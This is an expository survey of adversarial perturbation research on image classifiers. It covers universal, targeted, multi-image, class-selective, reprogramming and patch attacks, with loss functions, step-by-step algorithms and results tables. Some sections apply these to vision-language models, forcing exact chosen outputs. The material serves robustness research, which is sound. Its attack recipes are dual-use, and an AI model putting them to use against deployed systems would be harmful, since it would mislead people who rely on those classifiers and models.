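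With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so a targeted attack is no harder than an untargeted one. The gap between the distance to a chosen class and the distance to the nearest wrong class tends to grow with the number of classes, because each extra class may have a closer boundary. Suppose the distances to the wrong classes are drawn independently and uniformly between 1 and 10. The nearest wrong class is about 1.9 away on average if there are 9 wrong classes, and about 1.01 away if there are 999. A target picked at random is 5.5 away on average in both cases.

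A class that resembles c tends to have a small margin, which brings its boundary closer. But its score also responds to the pixels much as the score of c does, so ‖w_t‖ is small too, which moves the boundary away. A perturbation meant to produce "golf ball" may also produce a similar class such as "ping-pong ball" instead, which is enough for an untargeted attack but not for a targeted one.

Carlini and Wagner measured the gap on Inception-v3, a convolutional ImageNet classifier, using attacks that search for the smallest change that makes the model assign an image to class t. The attacks succeeded on all 1,000 images. The table gives the average size of the change on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

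| Norm | Any wrong class | Random target | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| ℓ0 (pixels) | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

In the ℓ2 norm, a random target needed three times the change of an untargeted attack, and the least likely class needed seven times. The ℓ∞ ratios are only 1.5 and 2.5, partly because the smallest possible change to a stored image is 0.004, one step on the 0–255 scale. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a random target needed about twice the ℓ2 change of the easiest target, and the hardest needed three times. The smaller gap fits the argument about the number of classes, although the network and images also differed.

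A weak attack makes targeting look much harder than it is. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, changed the label of every image when any wrong class would do, but it reached a random target class on only 2% of images and the least likely class on none. A version that takes many small steps reached the random target on 99% of images and the least likely class on 98%.

### How a generator network makes perturbations

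Carlini and Wagner's attack solves a new optimisation problem for every image. Poursaeed and colleagues instead trained a second neural network, the generator, to produce perturbations. Training adjusts the weights of the generator, not the entries of δ directly. For a universal perturbation, it works like this:

1. The attacker draws one random pattern the size of an image and keeps it fixed.
2. The generator turns the pattern into a perturbation. Its layers shrink the input, process it and enlarge it again.
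3. If the perturbation exceeds the budget, the attacker scales it down to fit.
4. The attacker adds it to a batch of training images, cuts the results back to valid pixel values and feeds them to the classifier under attack.
5. The gradient of the loss passes back through the classifier, whose weights stay as they are, to the generator, whose weights change.

For image-specific perturbations, the generator receives the image instead of the fixed pattern. Once trained, it takes 0.28 milliseconds per image and needs no further access to the classifier.

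Targeted and untargeted training differ only in the loss. The targeted loss is the logarithm of the cross-entropy for the target class t. For untargeted attacks, Poursaeed and colleagues used a loss that moved predictions either away from the correct class or towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, and the two worked about equally well.

Hayes and Danezis (2017) independently developed nearly the same idea and published it twelve hours later in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*. Their generator takes a new list of 100 random numbers each time, so one trained network can produce many different universal perturbations. On CIFAR-10, this variety did not lower the success rate.

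### The four-way comparison

Because the same approach covers all four combinations, Poursaeed and colleagues could compare them on one network, Inception-v3. They used an ℓ∞ budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale and averaged the targeted figures over ten randomly chosen classes.

| | Any wrong class | Chosen class | Cost of targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-specific | 98.3% | 89.1% | 9.2 points |
| Universal | 82.7% | 52.0% | 30.7 points |
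| Cost of universality | 15.6 points | 37.1 points | |

Targeting alone lowers the success rate by 9.2 percentage points, and universality alone lowers it by 15.6. If the two reductions added up, a targeted universal perturbation would succeed on 73.5% of images. It succeeds on 52.0%, which is 21.5 points lower.

A plausible reason is that a targeted universal attack lacks two advantages that other attacks have. An image-specific attack can use whatever in the photograph already suggests the target, and an untargeted universal attack can settle on the dominant labels that most images reach easily.

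This result depends on measuring the increase in percentage points. Targeting raises the failure rate of image-specific perturbations from 1.7% to 10.9%, more than sixfold, and that of universal ones from 17.3% to 48.0%, less than threefold. As a ratio, the increase is larger for image-specific perturbations, which rarely failed without a target.

The table also mixes two measures of success, the fooling rate in the untargeted column and the target success rate in the targeted column. The 82.7% comes from a loss based on logits, while the targeted perturbations used cross-entropy. Another untargeted universal perturbation for Inception-v3, in the appendix of the same paper, has a fooling rate of 79.2%, which would reduce the gap between the untargeted and targeted results to 27 points.

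The image-specific figures are probably too low, because a generator has to handle every image with the same weights. The budget of 10 is 0.039 on the 0–1 scale, and Carlini and Wagner's per-image search reached even the least likely class on this network with an average change of 0.01. In *Once a MAN*, Han, Dong and colleagues (2019) also got higher success rates from Poursaeed's generator, which reached a chosen class on 99.9% of images for VGG-16 and 99.7% for ResNet-152, though with a looser ℓ2 budget that permits every perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget of 10. With a strong enough attack, targeting would barely lower the success rate in the image-specific row. The contrast with the universal row would then be sharper, unless universal attacks improved as much.

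Targeted universal perturbations have improved somewhat. *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (Hashemi, Bär and colleagues, 2021) added a term to the generator's loss that raises activity in the classifier's first layer. With the same budget of 10, its targeted perturbations had an average success rate of 66.6% over ten random classes. Its untargeted ones had fooling rates of 90% to 96% on four networks, so a gap of at least 23 points remained. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) reports similar progress, but only for untargeted attacks. On AlexNet, its method had a fooling rate of 97.2%, compared with 88.6% for Poursaeed's generator.

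Hayes and Danezis tested universal perturbations on three networks, again with a budget of 10. On Inception-v3, their untargeted perturbation succeeded on 77.1% of images. Their targeted ones succeeded on 65.4% for "golf ball", 59.8% for "broccoli" and 53.3% for "stone wall", an average loss of 18 percentage points. The average loss was 21 points on ResNet-152 and 37 on VGG-19. The 31-point loss that Poursaeed and colleagues found is within this range, but changing the network can halve or double the loss.

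### Why the pattern looks like the target

Targeted universal perturbations often look like their target class. Hayes and Danezis could clearly see the dimples of a golf ball in theirs after amplifying the pattern, and Poursaeed and colleagues also saw patterns that resembled the target class. A universal perturbation can't rely on altering the details of a particular photograph, so it has to contain evidence for the target class that the network will recognise against almost any background.

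*Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* quantifies this account, in which the perturbation supplies the features and the image acts as noise. The paper feeds a network the image alone, the perturbation alone and the sum of the two, and records all 1,000 logits each time. It then compares each input's logits with the sum's using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none. The input with the higher correlation is taken to dominate the sum. To check this measure, the paper adds together 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 pairs, the network gives the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and the correlation identifies the right photograph in 96% of those cases.

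Zhang, Benz and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images*, give the correlations for a photograph of a lorikeet, a kind of parrot, on VGG-19:

| Added to the photograph | Correlation of the sum with the photograph | Correlation of the sum with the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| Untargeted image-specific perturbation | 0.95 | −0.01 |
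| Targeted image-specific perturbation | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Untargeted universal perturbation | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Targeted universal perturbation | 0.06 | 0.95 |

With the targeted universal perturbation, the network responded almost as if the lorikeet were not there and labelled the picture "sea lion" with a confidence that rounds to 100%. The image-specific perturbations also changed the label, but the logits for those perturbations alone had little relation to the result.

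The same analysis helps to explain failures. Some images contain evidence strong enough to outweigh the perturbation. A photograph of a pineapple kept its label when the team added a "sea lion" perturbation, and the correlations were 0.85 with the photograph and 0.28 with the perturbation. The pineapple photograph also kept its label when they added a photograph of a jeep. The team chose these single examples to illustrate the idea, but found the same pattern with other images, targets and networks.

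### Making perturbations from unrelated images

If the images are only background noise, an attacker should not need the classifier's training images. The team tested this by computing perturbations for ImageNet classifiers using images from three other datasets: COCO and VOC, which show everyday objects, and Places365, which shows scenes.

Their algorithm has no generator. It starts from a perturbation of zero and runs for 1,000 steps. At each step, it draws 32 images from the substitute collection, averages the gradient of the loss over them, updates the perturbation with a standard optimiser called Adam and rescales it to the ℓ∞ budget of 10. The loss for each image is

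max( highest other logit − logit of t, −κ ),

with κ = 10. Once the target leads by 10, the loss stops changing, so the optimiser can concentrate on images it has not yet won. The gradient passes only through the logit of t. The algorithm uses the highest other logit as a yardstick but does not try to lower it, since that would draw features of other classes into the perturbation. For the target "sea lion", this loss raised success on VGG-16 from 75.9% with cross-entropy to 82.8%, but on AlexNet it lowered success from 55.4% to 49.4%.

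Perturbations made from substitute images worked nearly as well as those made from ImageNet. On VGG-16, the average success rate over eight target classes was 75.0% with ImageNet images, 75.1% with COCO, 74.7% with VOC and 73.4% with Places365. The largest drop in any network's average was on VGG-19 with Places365, from 71.6% to 64.5%, and most of it came from one target, "fig", which fell from 74.4% to 24.3%. On Inception-v3, perturbations made from COCO images averaged 53.4%, slightly more than the 52.0% of Poursaeed's generator, which was trained on ImageNet.

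The background images that act as "noise" here need the structure of photographs, even though their subject does not matter. Zhang and colleagues also tried plain white images and random noise as backgrounds, and the resulting perturbations reached the target on less than 1% of photographs. VGG-19 classified the perturbation made on white as a sea lion when given it alone, so it did contain sea-lion features, but these were lost when it was added to a real picture. The network classified the perturbation made on random noise as a zebra.

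When the attacker has few images, original ones are also more useful than images from another dataset. With ten images, success on VGG-16 was 66.0% using ImageNet and 0.7% using Places365. With 100 images, the rates were 78.7% and 53.1%, and with 1,000 the difference disappeared.

The same experiments show where targeting makes an attack harder. All perturbations in the table below come from ImageNet images, and the targeted figures are averages over the eight classes.

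| Network | Labels changed, untargeted | Labels changed, targeted | Images in the chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.2% | 89.9% | 48.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 88.9% | 77.7% | 59.9% |
| VGG-16 | 94.3% | 92.5% | 75.0% |
| VGG-19 | 95.0% | 91.6% | 71.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 90.1% | 80.8% | 66.3% |

Targeting a class lowered the attack's success rate by between 19 percentage points (on VGG-16) and 48 (on AlexNet). On every network, more than half of this drop came from images that the perturbation moved to a wrong class other than the target. On AlexNet, these made up 41% of all images. A defender who cares about any misclassification therefore gains little when the attacker targets a class.

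### A simpler algorithm

*Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (Hirano and Takemoto, 2019) adapts the original universal algorithm by replacing DeepFool with a single gradient step towards the target class. The adapted algorithm keeps the step only if the model then assigns the image to that class.

On CIFAR-10, perturbations with 5% of the ℓ2 norm of an average image caused more than 80% of test images to be classified as the chosen class, and above 10%, the success rate was close to 100%. For ImageNet, Hirano and Takemoto used ℓ2 norm limits of 3,000 and 4,000, about 6% and 8% of the average image's norm, and tested the same three target classes as Hayes and Danezis.

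| Target | VGG-16, 6% | VGG-16, 8% | ResNet-50, 6% | ResNet-50, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 57.6% | 80.6% | 66.5% | 89.8% |
| Broccoli | 29.0% | 59.5% | 46.6% | 73.9% |
| Stone wall | 46.7% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 91.3% |

The original untargeted algorithm had a fooling rate of 90.3% on VGG-16 with an ℓ2 budget of 2,000. None of the three targets matched that rate, even with twice the budget. Part of the difference may come from the crude single step, which leaves the perturbation unchanged whenever it misses.

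Hirano and Takemoto attribute the lower rates on ImageNet mainly to its larger number of classes. This agrees with the geometric argument, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of class count, since the CIFAR-10 experiments also used much smaller images and different networks. They add that training images might have given better results than the validation images they used.

### Easy and hard targets

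An average over target classes can hide a wide range of success rates. On AlexNet, the perturbations of Zhang and colleagues succeeded on 72.3% of images when the target was "fig" and on 30.1% when it was "hand-held computer". Poursaeed and colleagues report individual rates for four universal perturbations, which target "soccer ball", "knot", "teapot" and "finch". These rates range from 61.8% to 74.1%, all well above the 52.0% average over their ten target classes.

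The order of difficulty among target classes changes from one network to another, so features of the classes themselves, such as a distinctive texture, can't fully explain it. "Combination lock" was the hardest of the eight targets on ResNet-152, at 54.1%, and the second easiest on GoogLeNet, at 66.9%. The order can also change with the method and the norm. Hirano and Takemoto found "broccoli" the hardest of their three targets on every network, whereas Hayes and Danezis had the least success with "stone wall". On CIFAR-10, Hayes and Danezis found "dog" and "ship" harder than other targets on VGG-19, but saw no such differences on ResNet-101 or DenseNet.

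Some classes do seem hard for a more general reason. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) uses a CLIP model to make targeted universal perturbations that transfer to other networks. On five networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, perturbations targeting "bicycle" succeeded on 85% to 96% of images, while those targeting "road" succeeded on only 15% to 27%. The paper attributes this to networks recognising some classes by colours or other coarse features, which a small perturbation can't easily imitate.

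### Transfer and newer models

Forcing a chosen class lowers the success rate most when the attacker can't see the model. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* includes a test in which a "sea lion" perturbation made for VGG-16 changed 36.7% of the labels that ResNet-152 assigned, but ResNet-152 labelled only 0.01% of the images as sea lions. The target class transferred at a useful rate only between the closely related VGG-16 and VGG-19, at 14% in one direction and 45% in the other. The rate was below 2% for every other pair of networks. The 85% to 96% for "bicycle" is a considerable advance on these results, even allowing for the smaller number of classes.

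Image-specific attacks have the same difficulty. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) tested how often such perturbations forced a randomly chosen target class on three transformer-based classifiers they were not made for. An established method succeeded on 0.6% to 2.8% of images, depending on the model. The paper's own method, which adds evidence for the target class to many parts of the image, raised this to between 1.0% and 7.7%.

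Results vary even more among vision-language models that answer in words. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) attacked several of them, using random pairs of images as source and target. Success generally rose with the budget and exceeded 45% on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, but it stayed at about 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision at every budget.

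## How many images and labels one perturbation can control

A targeted universal perturbation pushes every image towards the same class. A single perturbation δ can also push different images towards different classes, so that a classifier labels a cat as a "tree", a tortoise as a "plane" and a house as a "dinosaur". *Multi-attacks* (Fort, 2023) showed that this works for more than a hundred images at once, each with its own arbitrary target label.

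### Multi-attacks

The attacker picks n images x_1, …, x_n and a target class t_k for each, then minimises

(1/n) · Σ_k CE( f(x_k + δ), t_k ),

where CE is cross-entropy. A targeted universal attack uses the same average, but with one target for all the images. Fort minimised it with the Adam optimiser and set no budget for δ.

The main experiments attacked a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. The images were CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, and the targets were random ImageNet classes. In batches of up to about 160 images, every image had its assigned label after 200 optimisation steps. In larger batches, more images in total reached their targets, but some did not, and Fort suspects that the optimiser concentrated on the easier ones. The figure of 160 is not a firm maximum, because it depends on the number of steps and on the loss, which keeps rewarding extra confidence on images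 that already have their assigned label.

To vary the resolution, Fort shrank the images, added a perturbation at the same reduced resolution and enlarged the result to 224 by 224. More images reached their targets at higher resolutions, and the number seemed to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the resolution, though Fort judged this by eye from a graph. The largest change to any pixel value fell as resolution rose, but it stayed well above 8 on the 0–255 scale, a standard limit, so these results do not show how many images a faint perturbation could control. For single targets, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that the extra change needed to force a chosen class, compared with any wrong class, shrinks as the number of input dimensions grows.

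Fort also tested ensembles that averaged the logits of up to ten small networks trained on CIFAR-10. The larger the ensemble, the fewer images one perturbation could control. A ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10 with randomly shuffled labels was easier to attack than one trained on the real labels. A plausible reason is that a network that has memorised random labels treats similar images differently, which gives the attacker more differences to exploit.

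### The counting estimate

With n images and C classes, there are Cⁿ possible lists of targets. For example, two images and three classes give nine lists. Each perturbation produces only one list, so an attacker needs at least Cⁿ different perturbations to be able to produce every list.

Fort's toy model turns this into an estimate of how finely a network divides up the space around an image. Suppose that N regions of high confidence surround each image. A perturbation that reaches such a region for every image gives each one a random label, with all C classes equally likely and no connection between the labels of different images. It then produces the desired list with probability (1/C)ⁿ. Among N such perturbations, about N/Cⁿ will work. At least one should exist if N/Cⁿ ≥ 1, which gives

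n_max ≈ log N / log C.

For n = 160 and C = 1,000, log₁₀ N = 160 × 3 = 480, so N is about 10⁴⁸⁰. Fort concludes that defenders cannot feasibly protect a network by adding an example from every region to its training data.

The conclusion that each image has this many regions around it depends heavily on the toy model. In the straight-line approximation, an image has at most 1,000 regions around it, one per class. Giving image x_k the label t_k means satisfying 999 inequalities, one for each competing class. Some δ satisfies every inequality if all the gradients involved are linearly independent and there are no more inequalities than pixel values. For 150 images there are 149,850 inequalities, and δ has 150,528 entries. One perturbation, possibly a very large one, could then give 150 images any labels, although no image has more than 1,000 regions around it. The huge number comes from combining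 the images, because the same δ crosses different boundaries for each. N is better understood as the number of different effects a perturbation can have on the batch as a whole. The straight-line approximation has its own problem, since it suggests that n should grow with the number of pixels, much faster than the logarithmic growth Fort saw.

The assumption that labels are independent also fails for universal perturbations. In the toy model, sending 160 images to one class is as hard as sending each to a random class. In practice, a targeted universal perturbation can send more than half of new photographs to one class, because many images share boundary directions. The estimate can therefore apply only to arbitrary lists of labels.

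A multi-attack works only if the images respond differently to the same δ, whereas a universal perturbation works when they respond alike. Fort tested this by making 64 copies of one picture, adding different random noise to each, and trying to send them to 64 random classes with one δ. The attack failed when the noise was faint because the copies were too similar. Stronger noise eventually made them as easy to control as 64 unrelated pictures, but by then the network's confidence in the original class had dropped almost to zero.

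Arbitrary labels also have no pattern that could extend to new images. If the attacker assigns random targets to 160 photographs, there is no correct target for the 161st. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Semantic Router* that Fort's perturbations work only on the images used to make them. To control new images, the attacker needs a rule, such as "label every photocopier a castle", and the network must respond to photocopiers in a common way that the perturbation can use.

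A later paper by Fort, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023), measures the capacity for fixed lists more directly. A language model converts each token (a word or part of one) into a vector of numbers, its activations. Fort perturbed the activations of the first a tokens so that the model would continue n different texts with n different random sequences. The longest sequence that the attack could force, at a 50% success rate, was

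t_max = κ · f · a / n,

where f is the share of the activation values that the attacker may change and κ is a constant for each model. For Pythia-1.4B, κ was about 119. Perturbing one token's activations could therefore determine about 119 tokens after a single text, or about 15 after each of eight texts. The attacker has a roughly fixed amount of control, which the n texts have to share. These were again fixed lists, and Fort did not test the perturbations on new texts.

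### Fooling some classes and sparing the rest

The simplest useful rule is to fool the classifier on some classes and leave the others alone. An ordinary universal perturbation makes a system fail on almost everything, which its operators will soon notice. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, therefore looked for class-discriminative perturbations. They minimised

L = α · L_attack + β · L_spare.

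For an image from an attacked class, with c the label it had before the attack,

L_attack = max( f_c(x + δ) − max over i ≠ c of f_i(x + δ), 0 ).

This is the amount by which the original label's score exceeds the highest score of any other label, and it becomes zero once the label has changed. For an image from a spared class, L_spare is the cross-entropy between the network's new output and the original label. The team set α and β to 1 and drew half of each batch from the attacked classes, since the spared classes would otherwise outnumber them.

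The table shows results for perturbations with an ℓ∞ budget of 10 on a ResNet56 trained on CIFAR-100. The network's accuracy on clean images was around 70%, and the accuracy losses are in percentage points.

| Classes attacked | Accuracy lost on attacked classes | Accuracy lost on spared classes |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 in the dataset, without L_spare | 63.2 | 53.7 |
| First 5 in the dataset | 48.8 | 17.3 |
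| First 10 | 39.7 | 22.0 |
| First 21 | 34.9 | 22.4 |
| 5 kinds of natural outdoor scene | 67.6 | 12.1 |
| 5 kinds of flower | 30.8 | 24.2 |

In the first row, the attacker used only images from five classes, but the perturbation did nearly as much damage to the other 95. A perturbation made for a few classes is close to universal by default. Adding L_spare raised accuracy on the spared classes by 36 points but reduced the damage to the attacked classes by 14 points.

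The attack was most selective with up to 10 attacked classes or more than 90, and less so in between. Selectivity also depended on which classes were attacked. The difference between the two losses was 55 points for outdoor scenes and under 7 for flowers, although both groups have five classes and the perturbation had the same number of pixels. On ImageNet, with groups of three classes and a budget of 15, the difference ranged from 1.5 points for space objects on VGG-16 to 63 for aircraft on ResNet-152. A limit set only by the number of classes and pixels could not explain this range.

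Related classes were somewhat easier to attack together. On the same ResNet56, the difference averaged 34 points over CIFAR-100's 20 groups of five related classes, compared with 32 and 25 points for two arbitrary sets of five. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes another class-wise method, by Gupta and colleagues, which needs no data and relies on decision boundaries being nearly linear.

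### Moving one class to another

A double-targeted perturbation moves one source class to one chosen class, called the sink, and should leave everything else alone. *Label Universal Targeted Attack* (2019) had already argued for control over both the source and the target label. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the class-discriminative loss to

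L = L_1 + L_2 + α · L_spare.

L_1 is the same as L_attack above and removes the original label. L_2 raises the score of the sink class s and, like the loss behind the "sea lion" perturbations, stops changing once the target leads by a set amount, here D:

L_2 = max( max over i ≠ s of f_i(x + δ) − f_s(x + δ), −D ).

L_spare is again the cross-entropy with the original labels, now over all classes except the source.

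With an ℓ∞ budget of 15, the perturbations for ResNet-50 on ImageNet sent an average of 73.4% of source images and 16.7% of other images to the sink, over ten random pairs of classes. Without L_spare, the rates were 98.0% and 74.5% in tests on four of these pairs, so here too a perturbation trained on a single class was nearly universal.

The attacker can choose the balance by changing α. The table gives the rates for one pair from CIFAR-10, "deer" to "frog", and one from ImageNet, "photocopier" to "castle".

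| α | Deer sent to "frog" | Other images sent to "frog" | Photocopiers sent to "castle" | Other images sent to "castle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.0% | 68.4% | 98.0% | 60.6% |
| 0.5 | 90.1% | 37.8% | 94.0% | 31.5% |
| 1 | 84.6% | 28.0% | 94.0% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 70.8% | 15.3% | 90.0% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 29.4% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

For photocopiers, raising α from 0.1 to 2 lowered the attack's success by only 8 points and spared more than 50% of the other images. For deer, the same change lowered the attack's success by 27 points. At α = 10, the ImageNet attack stopped working altogether.

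These figures may overstate how selective the attack is, because they count a spared image as affected only if it is classified as the sink class, and not if it moves to another wrong class. The class-discriminative experiments measured lost accuracy, which includes every kind of error, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

German traffic signs were the easiest images to separate. On VGG-16, the perturbations sent 86.7% of source signs to the sink and only 1.2% of the others. Benz and colleagues suggest this is because signs of the same class look very similar. Moving three unrelated ImageNet classes to one sink was harder than moving one. On ResNet-50, the average success rate fell to 67.2%, and the share of other images sent to the sink rose to 28.7%. The team also tried moving several classes to several sinks, but with "limited success".

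### Several rules at once

A perturbation with several sources and several sinks can make a classifier perform a new task. In adversarial reprogramming, the attacker places small images, such as handwritten digits, inside a large frame of optimised pixels. The same frame has to make an ImageNet classifier label each 0 a "tench", each 1 a "goldfish" and so on for all ten digits. *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2021) investigates what determines whether this succeeds.

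Let g_k be the gradient of the loss for image k over the pixels in the frame, and let g be the average of these gradients. In the straight-line approximation, δ changes the average loss by δ · g. If every entry of δ must lie between −1 and 1, the largest possible reduction is ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g. Zheng and colleagues therefore measured alignment as

r = ‖g‖₁ / (average of ‖g_k‖₁),

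which is 1 if no entries cancel when averaged and 0 if they all do. Gradients that affect entirely different pixels also give r = 1, so a high value means that the images do not work against each other. They need not all call for the same change.

An AlexNet trained on ImageNet and reprogrammed to classify handwritten digits reached 90.1% accuracy on new digits. The same network reached only 46.0% when reprogrammed to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, and an AlexNet trained on Chinese digits reached only 21.8% on handwritten digits. The frame was the same size each time. Over 14 such tasks, the correlation between accuracy and r at the end of the optimisation was 0.98. Changing the size of the perturbed region had a smaller but not negligible effect. The smallest frame tested lowered the ImageNet-trained AlexNet's accuracy on digits from 90.1% to 76.5%.

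The correlation is strong evidence that successful attacks and aligned gradients occur together, but weaker evidence that alignment causes success. Alignment measured before the optimisation did not reliably predict accuracy. Two failed tasks had the highest initial alignment, above 92%, but it fell to about 5% by the end.

Li and colleagues extended this to models that give written answers to questions about images. They assigned a different target text to each of several classes and optimised a single frame 6 pixels wide. On new ImageNet photographs, Qwen2.5-VL gave exactly the assigned text 93% of the time with two classes and targets, 66% with five and 31% with nine. The attack is white-box, but its results go well beyond the limited success of 2020.

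Their results also help to distinguish two kinds of failure. If an attack fails on the images used to make it, either the perturbation lacks capacity or the optimiser has done badly. If it works on those images but fails on new ones, the perturbation does not exploit features that the images of a class share. With two targets and only 10 training images per class, the frame controlled LLaVA-1.5 on all the training images but only 10% of new ones. With 50 training images per class, it worked on 96% of the training images and 95% of new ones. The frame therefore had enough capacity in the first case, but 10 images per class were too few to show what each class has in common.

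Capacity becomes a problem as the number of targets grows. With eight targets, the frame worked on 96% of training images and 61% of new ones on InternVL3, but on only 55% and 26% on Qwen. Four 20-by-20 squares in the corners, with less than a quarter of the frame's pixels, failed on every training image on Qwen and LLaVA. Enlarging them to 40 by 40 raised success on new images to 58% on Qwen and 51% on LLaVA. Low success can also come from poor optimisation rather than a lack of capacity. With five targets and the same frame, an earlier method controlled Qwen on 1% of training images, while the method of Li and colleagues reached 90%.

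Some rules are impossible however many pixels the attacker controls. Suppose the model's image encoder never magnifies the distance between two images by more than a factor L. Adding the same δ to both images leaves the distance between them unchanged, so their encodings are at most L times that distance apart. If the two target texts need encodings further apart than this, no δ can produce both. Li and colleagues do not calculate L for real models, so their bound gives no numerical limit, but it explains why it is so hard to send near-identical images to different labels.

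The evidence suggests that control over a fixed list of images is limited mainly by capacity, which rises with the number of values the attacker can change. For rules that must hold on new images, the structure those images share usually matters before capacity does. An attacker can easily find a pattern that affects nearly all images, but has much more trouble finding one that affects only images of photocopiers.

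## What is lost when the perturbation must stay in a small region

A square of 32 by 32 pixels covers 2% of a 224 by 224 image. An attacker restricted to that square cannot change the other 98% of the pixel values, but can usually change those inside it as much as the pixel range allows. The linear approximation estimates how much larger these changes must be to make up for the smaller area.

### Area against strength

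If w is again the direction in which the new class gains fastest, a whole-image attack with a limit of ε per value closes the gap in scores by at most

ε · (|w_1| + … + |w_d|) = ε · ‖w‖₁.

An attacker restricted to a random share a of the values collects only the terms for those values. On average these add up to a share a of the total, so the gap closes by about

a · ε · ‖w‖₁.

Halving the region therefore costs as much as halving ε.

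Under an ℓ2 budget, the best change points along the part of w that lies inside the region. That part has, on average, a share a of the squared length of w, so the gap closes by about

√a · ε · ‖w‖₂.

Under an ℓ2 limit, confining the perturbation to a quarter of the area only halves the attack's strength. The loss is smaller than under a limit on each value because the attacker can use the entire ℓ2 budget inside the region. With a limit on each value, the attacker can't make larger changes inside the region to compensate for leaving the other values unchanged.

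*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) derives a single formula for these cases. For an ℓp budget, the factor is a^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The derivation fails for p = 1 because the best attack then puts its whole budget into the most sensitive value, so its effect depends on the largest entry of w in the region rather than the average entry.

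The ℓ2 result agrees with an earlier theorem by Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard. They proved that, for linear classifiers and for boundaries with limited curvature, the smallest perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace is about √(d/m) times as long as the smallest one overall. If m is a fraction a of d, the factor is 1/√a. If m is 1, the attacker can only move along one random line, and the factor is √d, which is 388 for ImageNet pictures, the same as for random noise. The theorem concerns distances to the boundary and doesn't give success rates.

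### Testing the rule

Godfrey and colleagues measured success rates on three networks: a small one for MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), a ResNet9 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 for ImageNet. For each image, they picked a new random set of its values and let projected gradient descent change only those. They repeated this for many budgets and set sizes, using 10,000 images for ImageNet. They counted any wrong prediction as a success, even if the network had made the same mistake before the attack.

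The curve of success against ε rises at a larger ε for smaller sets. Multiplying ε by a under the ℓ∞ budget, or by √a under the ℓ2 budget, made the curves almost coincide on all three datasets, so success depends on area and strength only through that product. On MNIST, the same held for random directions that mix all the pixels. The curves lined up less well under an ℓ1 budget, where the attack may also have worked poorly. The close fit under the other two budgets supports the view that networks are vulnerable because they respond almost linearly to small changes in many values at once.

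At a fixed ε, success fell sharply only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the values. If success depends on the product of a and ε, this threshold would change with ε. An attacker with a much larger ε than necessary could lose control of most of the image before the attack began to fail, while an attacker with a barely sufficient ε would succeed less often as soon as the region shrank.

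### How strong is a patch?

A patch may use the full range of pixel values, so ε = 255. Under the rule, a patch covering 5% of the image is equivalent to a whole-image perturbation of 0.05 × 255, or about 13 per value, and a patch covering 2% is equivalent to about 5 per value. Image-specific attacks often do considerable damage with a change of 2 per value, while the early universal attacks on ImageNet used 10. By this estimate, a 2% patch is strong enough to fool a classifier on one photograph but has only half the usual budget for a universal attack.

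The estimate is rough, partly because a pixel can't always change by the full 255. A pixel with a value of 100 can rise by at most 155 or fall by at most 100. If the attacker needs to raise and lower values equally often, the average available change is 127.5, which halves the two equivalents to about 6 and 2.5.

Godfrey and colleagues also let the attacker change values scattered at random across the image, whereas a patch is one connected block. The classifier is probably much more sensitive to a block over a dog's face than to one of the same size over the sky behind it. Their attacks were untargeted and made for one image at a time, so the rule may not hold for patches that must force a chosen class or work on many images.

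The most serious problem is that a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. A patch replaces the content beneath it, so the original gradient is a poor guide to how the network will respond. This can help the attacker. The universal noise squares of Karmon and colleagues covered about 2% of the image and produced the target class in 74.1% of attempts. The whole-image universal perturbations of Poursaeed and colleagues, with a budget of 10, reached their targets on 52.0% of images. The experiments differ too much for a precise comparison, but the rule gives the squares at most half the strength of the whole-image perturbations, so it probably understates what a patch can do.

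### Scattered pixels

An attacker who may change only a few values, but can choose which ones, does far better than the rule suggests. The one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues changed the label of about 71% of the CIFAR-10 images tested, and one pixel is about 0.1% of a 32-by-32 picture. Croce and colleagues changed 50 pixels, also about 0.1%, in ImageNet pictures and raised the error rate to 98.2% for a VGG-16 and 95.8% for a ResNet-50. Those rates include images that the networks misclassified without any attack.

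The rule equates 0.1% of the image at full strength with a change of 0.25 per value, a quarter of the smallest step a stored image allows. Randomly placed pixels should almost never succeed with so little. The attacks of Su and of Croce and their colleagues instead search for good positions and colours together. Croce and colleagues' method works like this:

1. It picks 50 pixels at random and gives each an extreme colour, with red, green and blue all fully on or fully off.
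2. It swaps some of these pixels for others, with new random colours.
3. It keeps the swap if the correct class's lead over the other classes shrinks, and otherwise goes back.
4. It repeats this up to 10,000 times, swapping fewer pixels as it goes.

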